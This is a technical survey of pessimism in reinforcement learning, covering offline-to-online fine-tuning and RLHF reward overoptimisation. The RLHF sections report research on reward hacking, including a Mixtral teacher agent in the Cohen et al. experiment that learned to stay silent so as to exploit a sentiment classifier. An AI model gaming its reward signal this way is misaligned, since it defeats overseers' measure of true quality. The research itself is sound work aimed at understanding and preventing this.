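Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no fixed penalty can be right. They measured the bias in the value estimates of SAC-style agents and found that it varied between tasks, stages of training and even repeated runs of the same agent. Their method, GPL, subtracts β times the average disagreement between critics and adjusts β to bring the estimated bias to zero. It estimates the bias without extra trials by assuming that the critic is roughly right about recorded actions, an assumption they concede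 may not hold for deep networks.

GPL also begins training with some optimism. In the extended version, *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the policy uses β − λ in place of β, and λ shrinks over time. If two critics estimate 4 and 6 and β is 0.5, the cautious value is 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. With λ = 0.8, the coefficient is −0.3 and the policy uses 5.6 instead. The targets still use the cautious value.

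All these methods accept that a critic needs some adjustment for uncertainty. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, questioned that. They built 64 versions of SAC by combining three kinds of regularisation and tested them on 14 robot-control tasks, with ten runs of each:

- changes to the critic's targets, namely clipped double Q-learning, TOP or GPL;
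- general network regularisers, namely layer normalisation, spectral normalisation (which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input) or weight decay;
- methods that help a network keep learning, such as resetting all its parameters from time to time.

Network regularisation and resets generally helped more than changes to the targets. Adding a pessimistic target to an agent that already used regularisation or resets often made it perform worse. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to do so. GPL was the least robust of the target methods, despite its good results in the original paper. TOP was an exception among these methods and worked well on one of the two groups of tasks.

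If a network can avoid large overestimates without a penalty for uncertainty, the agent is less likely to avoid unfamiliar actions. That may explain the result, but the averages do not separate the effect of better exploration from that of more accurate values. No regulariser was best on every task. Layer normalisation was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did very poorly on a group of robot-arm tasks, where spectral normalisation worked better. These agents also learned online, so the results do not show that an offline agent could learn well without pessimism.

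In 2026, Gao and colleagues still recommended moderately pessimistic critics and warned that too much pessimism hinders online exploration. Their method subtracts a random multiple of the predicted spread of returns, so the penalty is sometimes close to zero. But like MOPO's penalty, it may reflect the environment's randomness as well as a lack of data.

### Delayed rewards in robot control

The usual versions of HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid reward the robot at every step, so they are a weak test of exploration. In *Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (2024), Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues made some of these tasks harder by removing the reward for staying healthy. In a "very delayed" version, the robot also earned nothing for moving forward until it had covered a set distance.

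PBAC trains ten critics, each with its own policy. The agent picks one policy at random and follows it for a number of steps, much as in posterior sampling. This matters on a long chain, where an agent whose current critic predicts a reward at the end, rightly or wrongly, will keep going instead of picking a new policy at every step. The training objective also pushes the critics' estimates apart where the data do not make them agree. Each policy learns to maximise its own critic's estimate instead of the lowest of the ten.

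The table compares PBAC with BEN, a Bayesian exploration method, and DRND, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar states and actions to SAC. The figures are averages of the middle half of ten runs:

| Task | BEN | DRND | PBAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, usual rewards | 5,579 | 3,337 | 6,428 |
| Ant, very delayed | 2,051 | −3 | 4,513 |
| Humanoid, usual rewards | 1,706 | 5,144 | 2,372 |
| Humanoid, delayed | 6 | 6 | 690 |

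DRND did best on the usual Humanoid task but learned almost nothing on the version with delayed rewards. Tasdighi and colleagues explain that the usual task gives a reward of 5 per step just for staying upright, so random exploration is sufficient and more reliable there. PBAC was the only method to make progress without that reward, although its results varied widely between runs. Success on tasks with frequent rewards is therefore poor evidence that an agent will find a delayed reward.

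### When an error cannot be undone

Optimism relies on being able to try again. In the problem that Rashid and colleagues analyse, every episode restarts after H steps, so a mistake loses at most one episode's reward. The factory machine never restarts, so it earns nothing after it breaks. An optimistic agent that has not seen a breakdown will run a worn machine, which has a three in four chance of breaking within two runs. Even one such test lowers the expected return from 7.63 to 4.43. A company with a thousand identical machines might accept that loss to learn the breakdown rate, but someone whose only machine broke could not use what they had learned.

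OAC's limit on KL divergence keeps exploration near the current policy, which makes a catastrophic action less likely but does not rule one out.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a more cautious design in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent can ask a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, to choose an action for it. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates from experience. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set level, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It defers to the mentor when a plausible estimate of what the mentor would achieve exceeds that value.

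Raising the level makes the agent more pessimistic. Suppose the agent assigns a 60% probability to a worn machine having a 0.02 chance of breaking down, 30% to a 0.2 chance and 10% to a 0.5 chance. At a level of 50%, it considers only the first model and runs the machine. At 95%, it considers all three and services the machine.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually becomes at least about as high as the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, then with a chosen high probability it never causes an event of a given kind that has not happened before, even if its designers did not think to describe that event. This is because some model on the list fits everything observed so far but predicts no reward ever again after such an event. No observation can contradict that model before the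 event happens, so the agent keeps it in the set and avoids the event.

The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The agent's list of models must include the true environment, and the agent must start by assigning enough probability to the models that predict disaster. It must also be able to learn to predict the mentor's behaviour. Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, so the proof shows what this kind of caution could achieve in principle but doesn't explain how to build it.

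The mentor also has to do the exploring. The agent can learn about the reward at the end of the 20-step chain if the mentor walks there, but if the mentor always leaves at the first step for 0.01, the agent can satisfy the guarantee by doing the same forever. This limitation is reasonable where a competent mentor exists and a single mistake could do more harm than missing a reward. The protection also covers only unprecedented events. Once the mentor has broken a machine, breakdowns are no longer unprecedented, and the agent will avoid another only if its models and rewards show that breakdowns are bad.

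## Relaxing caution when new data arrive

An agent trained on a fixed dataset may later act and learn from the results. Researchers call this offline-to-online fine-tuning. The agent now needs less pessimism because it can test the actions it overrates. But its performance often drops sharply as soon as fine-tuning begins and can take a long time to recover.

### The drop at the switch

On the machine's log, pessimistic value iteration with a margin of 4/√n finds the best policy, but its value estimates are far too low. Three numbers for a worn machine show why this causes trouble later:

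- servicing it is really worth 7.63;
- the agent estimates that servicing it is worth 0.31;
- running it for an hour, then following the best policy, is really worth 4.43.

Suppose the agent now controls a fleet of identical machines and trains only on new records, without a margin. It tries running a few worn machines and learns that running one is worth about 4.43. Since this is more than 0.31, its low estimate for servicing one, it stops servicing worn machines, and its return from a worn machine falls from 7.63 to 1.82. The poor results do not make it resume servicing, because 1.82 is still more than 0.31. The agent recovers only after it has serviced enough worn machines to correct the low estimate.

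Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed this pattern in conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions missing from the data. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and place an object. When fine-tuning began, the value estimates jumped and the success rate fell. The success rate recovered as the estimates reached the right scale.

Low estimates can also spread through bootstrapping. Suppose a good action is worth 8, but the new data show it leading to a state that the critic wrongly values at 1. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target is 0.9, so training lowers the good action's estimated value too. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this a "downward spiral" in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. When they removed the old data during fine-tuning, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) fell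 to almost no successes on a simulated kitchen task and never recovered. They distinguish "unlearning", a drop from which the agent may recover, from "forgetting", which destroys so much of the earlier training that recovery is nearly impossible.

### Calibrating the pessimistic values

Cal-QL stops the penalty from pushing values below what the behaviour policy earns. If V_b(s) is the behaviour policy's value in state s, the penalty in CQL becomes

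α · [average of max(Q(s, a), V_b(s)) over the policy's actions − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions]

When Q(s, a) is below V_b(s), the maximum of the two equals V_b(s), so lowering Q(s, a) further no longer reduces the penalty. Values above V_b(s) are still penalised as before. The method needs no extra hyperparameter, and V_b can be estimated from the rewards that followed each recorded state.

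In the machine example, the operators' policy is worth 6.42 from a worn machine. If the estimate for servicing stays at or above that level, an action worth 4.43 cannot displace it. But the accuracy of this floor depends on the log. A model built from counts over the 62 logged hours, which include no breakdowns, gives the operators' policy a value of 7.73, slightly more than the true value of the best policy.

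Nakamoto and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks involving mazes, a kitchen, a robot hand and object manipulation. The table gives average scores out of 100. Regret is the average shortfall during fine-tuning, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). SAC has no penalty for actions outside the data.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL throughout | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
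| CQL, then SAC on old and new data | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC on old and new data, no pretraining | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Removing the penalty all at once left the agent performing worse than before fine-tuning, even though it kept the old data. Calibration helped most when the old data were narrow. In a maze with broad data, CQL's values were already high enough, and it performed about as well without calibration as with it.

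In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), however, agents fine-tuned with Cal-QL performed worse than those fine-tuned with IQL in every environment tested.

### Mixing old and new data without a penalty

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* that pessimism is not necessary, despite the poor result for SAC with old data. Their method, RLPD, starts with untrained networks and takes half of every training batch from the old data and half from the new. It also uses layer normalisation, an ensemble of ten critics, and several updates per step.

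Layer normalisation limits the size of the signals that reach the critic's last layer. The critic's value estimate therefore cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the size of that layer's weights, even for an action far from the data. This prevents runaway estimates without penalising unfamiliar actions, so the agent can still try them.

Across 21 tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, and scored 2.5 times as high on one door-opening task. It solved all six AntMaze tasks in less than a third of the steps that earlier methods used. Layer normalisation mattered most when data were scarce. With only 22 expert demonstrations out of the original 500 recorded episodes, RLPD still beat earlier results on the robot-hand tasks, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of them. On the hardest maze, even the mild pessimism of taking the lower of two critics' estimates made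 performance worse than using one critic.

An RLPD agent starts with no useful behaviour, so it performs badly for a while, which may be unacceptable on a real machine.

### Warming up, then dropping the old data

Zhou and colleagues wanted to keep the pretrained policy but not the old data, which can be expensive to store and slow to train on. Their method, WSRL, works in three steps:

1. Run the pretrained policy for 5,000 steps without changing it.
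2. Discard the old data and start training on these new records.
3. Continue with SAC, using ten critics and layer normalisation but no penalty for leaving the data.

The warm-up records give the critic the actual rewards that the pretrained policy receives in the situations it visits. They worked better than the same number of records from the old dataset. WSRL learned faster than the other methods that trained without the old data, and usually faster than methods that kept them.

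Zhou and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm that had to insert a peg. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, the agent succeeded in all 20. A method based on RLPD, with the same prior data but no pretraining, succeeded in none after 50 minutes. This is strong evidence for pretraining, though it comes from one task.

Warm-up does not always prevent the initial drop. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) varied the length of warm-up and found that no length reliably prevented early collapse. Holding the new critic close to the old one slowed the change in values but did not prevent the collapse either.

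### Holding on to the pretrained policy for a while

Cho and colleagues therefore constrain the policy instead. ANCHOR subtracts a penalty of w times the KL divergence between the current policy and the pretrained one, and lowers w linearly to zero. It also keeps a small part of CQL's penalty throughout.

As with a uniform reference policy, the best policy for a fixed critic is proportional to the reference policy times exp(Q/w). Suppose the pretrained policy services a worn machine 99% of the time, and the critic's mistaken estimates are 0.31 for servicing and 4.43 for running. With w = 4, the agent runs the machine only 3% of the time. This rises to 38% with w = 1 and 97% with w = 0.5. If w falls linearly from 4 to 0 over 100,000 steps, it reaches 1 at step 75,000. By then, the agent will have serviced many worn machines, so the critic has had time to correct its estimate.

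Over six tasks and 400,000 online steps, ANCHOR had the best average final success rate and much smaller early drops than most alternatives. Removing the constraint from the start caused collapse in all three tasks tested, while never relaxing it limited later improvement. The benefit was small when the pretrained policy was poor. In a very large maze, the agent never improved on its starting policy, since protecting old behaviour does not help an agent find a reward it has never seen.

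A penalty for departing from the data can also have a different effect once the data change. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, studied methods that train a separate model to imitate the data. If this model keeps training after the old data are gone, it fits the agent's own limited experience, which erases the original behaviour and narrows exploration. Freezing the model after pretraining substantially improved fine-tuning across seven groups of tasks.

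### Whether to trust the policy or the old data

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, offer a simple way to choose between these approaches: compare the pretrained policy's average return with the average return in the dataset. If the policy is better, stay near the policy. If the data are better, keep replaying them. They tested this in 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining method:

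| Pretrained policy compared with data | Staying near the policy won | No clear difference | Replaying old data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Similar | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Worse | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The prediction was correct in 45 cases, and the clear opposite of the prediction occurred in three. When the policy was better than the data, a warm-up beat keeping the full offline penalty in 27 of 32 cases. When the policy was worse, discarding the pretrained networks and starting again with the old data was often best. Using the critic's estimates instead of real returns lowered the prediction's accuracy from 71% to 51%, so comparing the policy with the data requires some real trials, which the warm-up episodes can provide.

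The comparison assumes that the task stays the same. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it changes. In its first experiments, the most pessimistic of four pretrained policies did best on the original task, and the most optimistic did best after the dynamics and rewards changed. The proposed method keeps several policies and uses a bandit to choose among them as the agent acts.

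### When old data replace exploration

Theory explains why an agent with good old data may not need an optimism bonus. Let V* be the best possible value from the starting state, V̂ the agent's highest estimate there, and V(π) the true value of the policy it follows. Nakamoto and colleagues split the loss in each episode into two parts:

V* − V(π) = (V* − V̂) + (V̂ − V(π))

The first part is large if the agent underestimates the best policy, and it stays small when the old data cover that policy. The second part is large if the agent overestimates its own policy, an error that new data correct. On the 20-step chain, a log of successful walks to the end would make the search unnecessary, but a log that stops at step 19 would not, because it would not contain the reward.

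According to Nakamoto and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Song and colleagues bounds the total loss over K episodes by roughly C · H · √(dK), where H is the length of an episode, d measures the complexity of the problem, and C measures how badly the old data cover the best policy. The bound on the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but if C is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many episodes.

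For an idealised Cal-QL, the bound is the smaller of two quantities, again without constants and logarithms:

- C_b · H · √(dK), where C_b is at most C;
- K · (V* − V_b) + H · √(d_b K), where d_b is at most d.

Calibration reduces C and d because it rules out value functions below V_b. The second quantity does not depend on coverage, but its first term grows with every episode unless the behaviour policy is nearly optimal. Calibration is therefore most promising when competent operators produced the data.

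Sometimes the old data make new interaction unnecessary. When the best action is clearly better than the second best, an earlier method required either the size of that gap or extra data collected online. Liu and colleagues prove that their method requires neither if the data cover the best policy and allow sufficiently accurate value estimates.

### A rule for lowering the penalty

With a table of values, the rule is to recompute each margin from the combined number of old and new records, so caution decreases only where there is new evidence. If the margin is 1/√n, servicing 30 more worn machines lowers the margin for that action from 0.32 to 0.16. The margin for running a worn machine stays at 0.71 until someone runs one.

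Neural critics lack reliable counts, and ANCHOR lowers its constraint by the number of steps. A reasonable substitute is to apply the same square-root rule to the total number of new records:

1. Run the pretrained policy for n₀ steps, note its average return, and save a copy.
2. After n new records, including the warm-up, set the penalty to its starting strength times √(n₀/n).
3. If the average return falls below the warm-up level by more than chance would explain, go back to the previous strength and collect more data before trying again.

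With n₀ = 5,000, the penalty halves by 20,000 records and falls to a tenth by 500,000. This rule of thumb comes from the tabular case and is untested as an algorithm. An overall count can also lower the penalty for untried actions, so new records of familiar behaviour should not count as evidence about those actions.

A drop in return soon after the penalty is reduced is the clearest sign that it was reduced too fast. Another sign is that the policy moves quickly away from the pretrained one without its return improving. If the old data are still available, the critic's error on them can also help detect the problem. In one example from Li and colleagues, where the pretrained policy was worse than the data, this error exceeded 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps after a warm-up, and the value estimates diverged. In a case where the policy was better than the data, the error peaked near 100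 and the estimates did not diverge. The error on new data is less useful, because Zhou and colleagues found that it stayed small throughout.

The critic's measurements cannot replace real returns. Cho and colleagues found that measures based on Q-values did not reliably predict early collapse. Even a drop in return can be temporary. In the 2025 comparison of fine-tuning methods, an IQL agent controlling the Hopper robot got much worse at first but ended above its starting level after a million steps. If such a drop would be harmful, the saved policy can take over while the critic keeps learning from the recorded data.

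## Fine-tuning language models on limited feedback

A language model can serve as a policy, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. Each episode then lasts one step, as in a bandit, but there are so many possible answers that the data cover almost none of them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some of those scores are too high, and training favours the answers that receive them, just as an agent picks the actions it overestimates. Researchers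 call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring this effect requires the true reward, but human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models' answers against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

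The gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the gain in gold reward was close to

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling;
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose its form from results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

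With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work found the same pattern in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that overoptimisation can begin during the first pass through the training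 data.

The 2022 study did not find a clear law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the starting model, the average gain is then at most

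σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K in the formula reflects how far the policy may move. The other term reflects what it can know. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about the rest, so the policy can at best pick the highest of about 2pM random draws, and that maximum grows very slowly.

The formula suggests letting K grow with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only 2.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural).

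In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth in the reward more firmly than they support the square-root formula. No people supplied labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

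### Why a KL penalty can fail

The usual objective in RLHF is the average predicted reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, the reverse of its role in the earlier formulas for uniform policies. As with the earlier KL penalties, the best policy has the form

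π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

where r̂(y) is the predicted reward of answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times. The reward model scores that answer 1 instead of 0, and correctly scores every other answer 0. With β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the bad answer's weight by exp(20), or about 485 million. Its weight is then about 485, compared with 1 for all the other answers together, so the policy gives the bad answer 99.8% of the time.

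The penalty is too weak because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. A model that always gives the bad answer has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000) = 13.8. Multiplying this by β gives a penalty of 0.69, which is less than the false gain of 1.

### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

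½ · Σ π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

For a policy that always gives the bad answer, this is about 500,000, so the penalty at β = 0.05 is about 25,000.

This penalty implements pessimism because it grows with a bound on the reward model's error on the policy's answers. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the reference model, and let C(π) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y), which is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average size of the error on the policy's own answers to at most √(C(π) · ε²). In the example, ε² is one in a million and C is a million for a policy that always gives the bad answer, so the bound is 1, which equals the overestimate. A penalty that grows with C therefore acts like a margin for uncertainty without requiring a count of records.

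The method, called χPO, changes one function in DPO's objective so that it penalises both divergences. For rewards between 0 and R, the new policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, instead of exp(R/β). In the example, the bad answer's final probability is:

| β | KL penalty alone | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0004% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
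| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.0018% |

A larger β would also make the KL penalty safe here, but it could prevent real improvements. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, have a probability of 0.5% each, and all remaining answers are worth 0. The comparisons include neither rare answer, and the reward model swaps their values. With β = 0.05, the policy gives the worthless rare answer 99.5% of the time under the KL penalty alone, but gives the decent answer 95% of the time under the combined penalty. Even with the best β for each penalty, the policy earns about 0.08 less than the decent answer is worth under the KL penalty and 0.02 less under the combined one.

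The formal guarantee resembles the one for pessimism in a table. With n comparisons, the loss relative to any policy π* is of the order of √(C(π*)/n), so the data need to cover only the policy that one hopes to match. This requires several conditions:

- the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and both answers come from the reference model;
- the language model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty;
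- the differences in reward that its probabilities imply stay within a known limit;
- β suits C(π*), which nobody knows in advance, although a default β gives a weaker guarantee.

The bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 if rewards range from 0 to 5. If people's preferences do not follow from any reward function, for example because they are circular, no method can have a guarantee of this kind.

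In a preliminary test, a one-billion-parameter model learned to summarise posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO and DPO performed about equally at the usual setting (first row). χPO's advantage was that it tolerated long training and a weak penalty. Some of that advantage may come simply from χPO having a stronger penalty at the same β, which the test cannot rule out because it did not include DPO with β above 0.05.

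### Ensembles and pessimism at answer time

Developers can also make the reward model itself pessimistic. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores in one of three ways. Suppose three models score two answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.21 |
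| Second | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The average favours the first answer because of one high score, and the two cautious rules favour the second. As with ensembles of critics, none of the rules helps if all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues later reported, in the title of a paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also need more memory and computing, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims for a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both.

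Best-of-n sampling also needs caution, although it leaves the language model unchanged. A one-in-a-million bad answer appears 0.1% of the time among a thousand candidates but 63% of the time among a million, and the reward model then picks it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) instead use rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects candidates at random, to apply a chi-squared penalty when the model answers. They prove that more candidates do not make this method worse. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n sampling's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their pessimistic method kept its gains.

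No method can fully compensate for a poor reward model or poor coverage. The same paper proves that in the worst case, any method loses at least ¼ · √(C · ε²) relative to a policy with coverage C.

### Staying near an imitator

All these penalties rely on the reference model being trustworthy, but in practice it has learned to imitate people from limited data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to the reference model and still behave very differently from the people the model imitates.

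Suppose a person never presses a certain button. An imitator that adds one imaginary press and one imaginary refusal to 998 records of the person not pressing it gives pressing a probability of 1/1,000. An agent that always presses the button then has a KL divergence of log(1,000) = 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. With about ten times as many records, the divergence from the imitator would rise only to 9.2 nats.

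The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns some probability to every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and favours simple ones. For each explanation, there is a slightly longer one in which the person behaves the same way until some new event happens, and then does whatever maximises the agent's reward. Data from before the event can't rule out this longer explanation, so it keeps some probability. Once the event happens, the agent can maximise its reward with only limited KL divergence from the imitator. More data reduce this problem extremely slowly because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

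The researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a chat and earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. With a divergence budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget at the start. After a few silences, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teacher in 89% of comparisons. The experiment supports the idea that agents exploit simple behaviour that an imitator cannot rule out, but it does not test the full theorem. It also suggests limiting the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token, the short piece of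 text a model produces at each step.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of a person's behaviour assigns to it. If the true explanation is among them, a policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large model.

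### Training on checked answers

Computers can check answers to many maths and programming problems automatically, so training on them needs no learned reward model. Flawed tests can still reward wrong answers, but there is usually less error for a KL penalty to guard against. The penalty may also make it harder for the model to find new ways of solving problems. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, dropped the penalty. ProRL, from the same year, kept it but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that the model could keep moving away from its starting point.

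The main argument for keeping some restraint is the risk of entropy collapse, in which a model comes to give nearly the same answer every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a feedback loop in which training makes successful answers more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes to learn from. If a useful method has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred attempts. If training on other methods lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the chance over a hundred attempts falls to about 10%.

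*ReToolSQL* (2026) provides evidence for using a temporary KL penalty. When a small Gemma model learned to write database queries without the penalty, its entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy then stopped improving. With a small penalty that faded during training, accuracy kept rising well past that point. This is a single comparison on one task, but it links the loss of variety in the model's outputs to the stall in accuracy.

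Training can also preserve variety without a KL penalty, by adjusting the limit that common methods place on how much one update can change a token's probability. This limit is relative, so at 20% it lets a token at 80% rise to 96%, but a token at 1% only to 1.2%. DAPO raised the upper limit, a change called Clip-higher. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that this preserves more of the updates that increase entropy, which partly counteracts entropy collapse. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) varies the limits during training to raise and lower entropy on a schedule, and reports better results on several benchmarks.

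Keeping the penalty does not guarantee variety either. *ARMOR* (2026) reset the reference to the current best model, as ProRL's approach would suggest, but the model still came to rely on a few shortcuts. The usual KL penalty discourages answers that the reference rarely gives, but it hardly penalises a model for abandoning some of the reference's good answers. A very large penalty weight, β, discouraged all changes, including useful ones.

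Reversing the direction of the KL divergence penalises abandoning answers more heavily, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this can fail too. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, one has an average reward 0.1 higher, and β = 0.01. The weaker strategy ends up with a probability of about 0.005% under the usual penalty and 4.8% under the reversed one. The better strategy still dominates in both cases, and more so as β shrinks.

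*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective itself, because maximising average reward gives no incentive for variety. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. The KL penalty then only has to keep the model near its reference. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes KL-Cov, a narrower remedy from 2025 that applies a KL penalty only to tokens where high probability and better-than-expected reward go together most strongly, since reinforcing those tokens reduces entropy most.

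These results favour controlling variety directly when the checker is reliable, optionally with a light or fading KL penalty. They do not support dropping the penalty when a learned reward model scores the answers, because more exploration would then also find more answers that the reward model scores too highly.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that entropy does not measure whether the model's likely answers are correct. It helps to also track how many problems the model solves in at least one of many attempts. In the *ReToolSQL* run without a penalty, extra attempts had less room to improve results after entropy collapsed.
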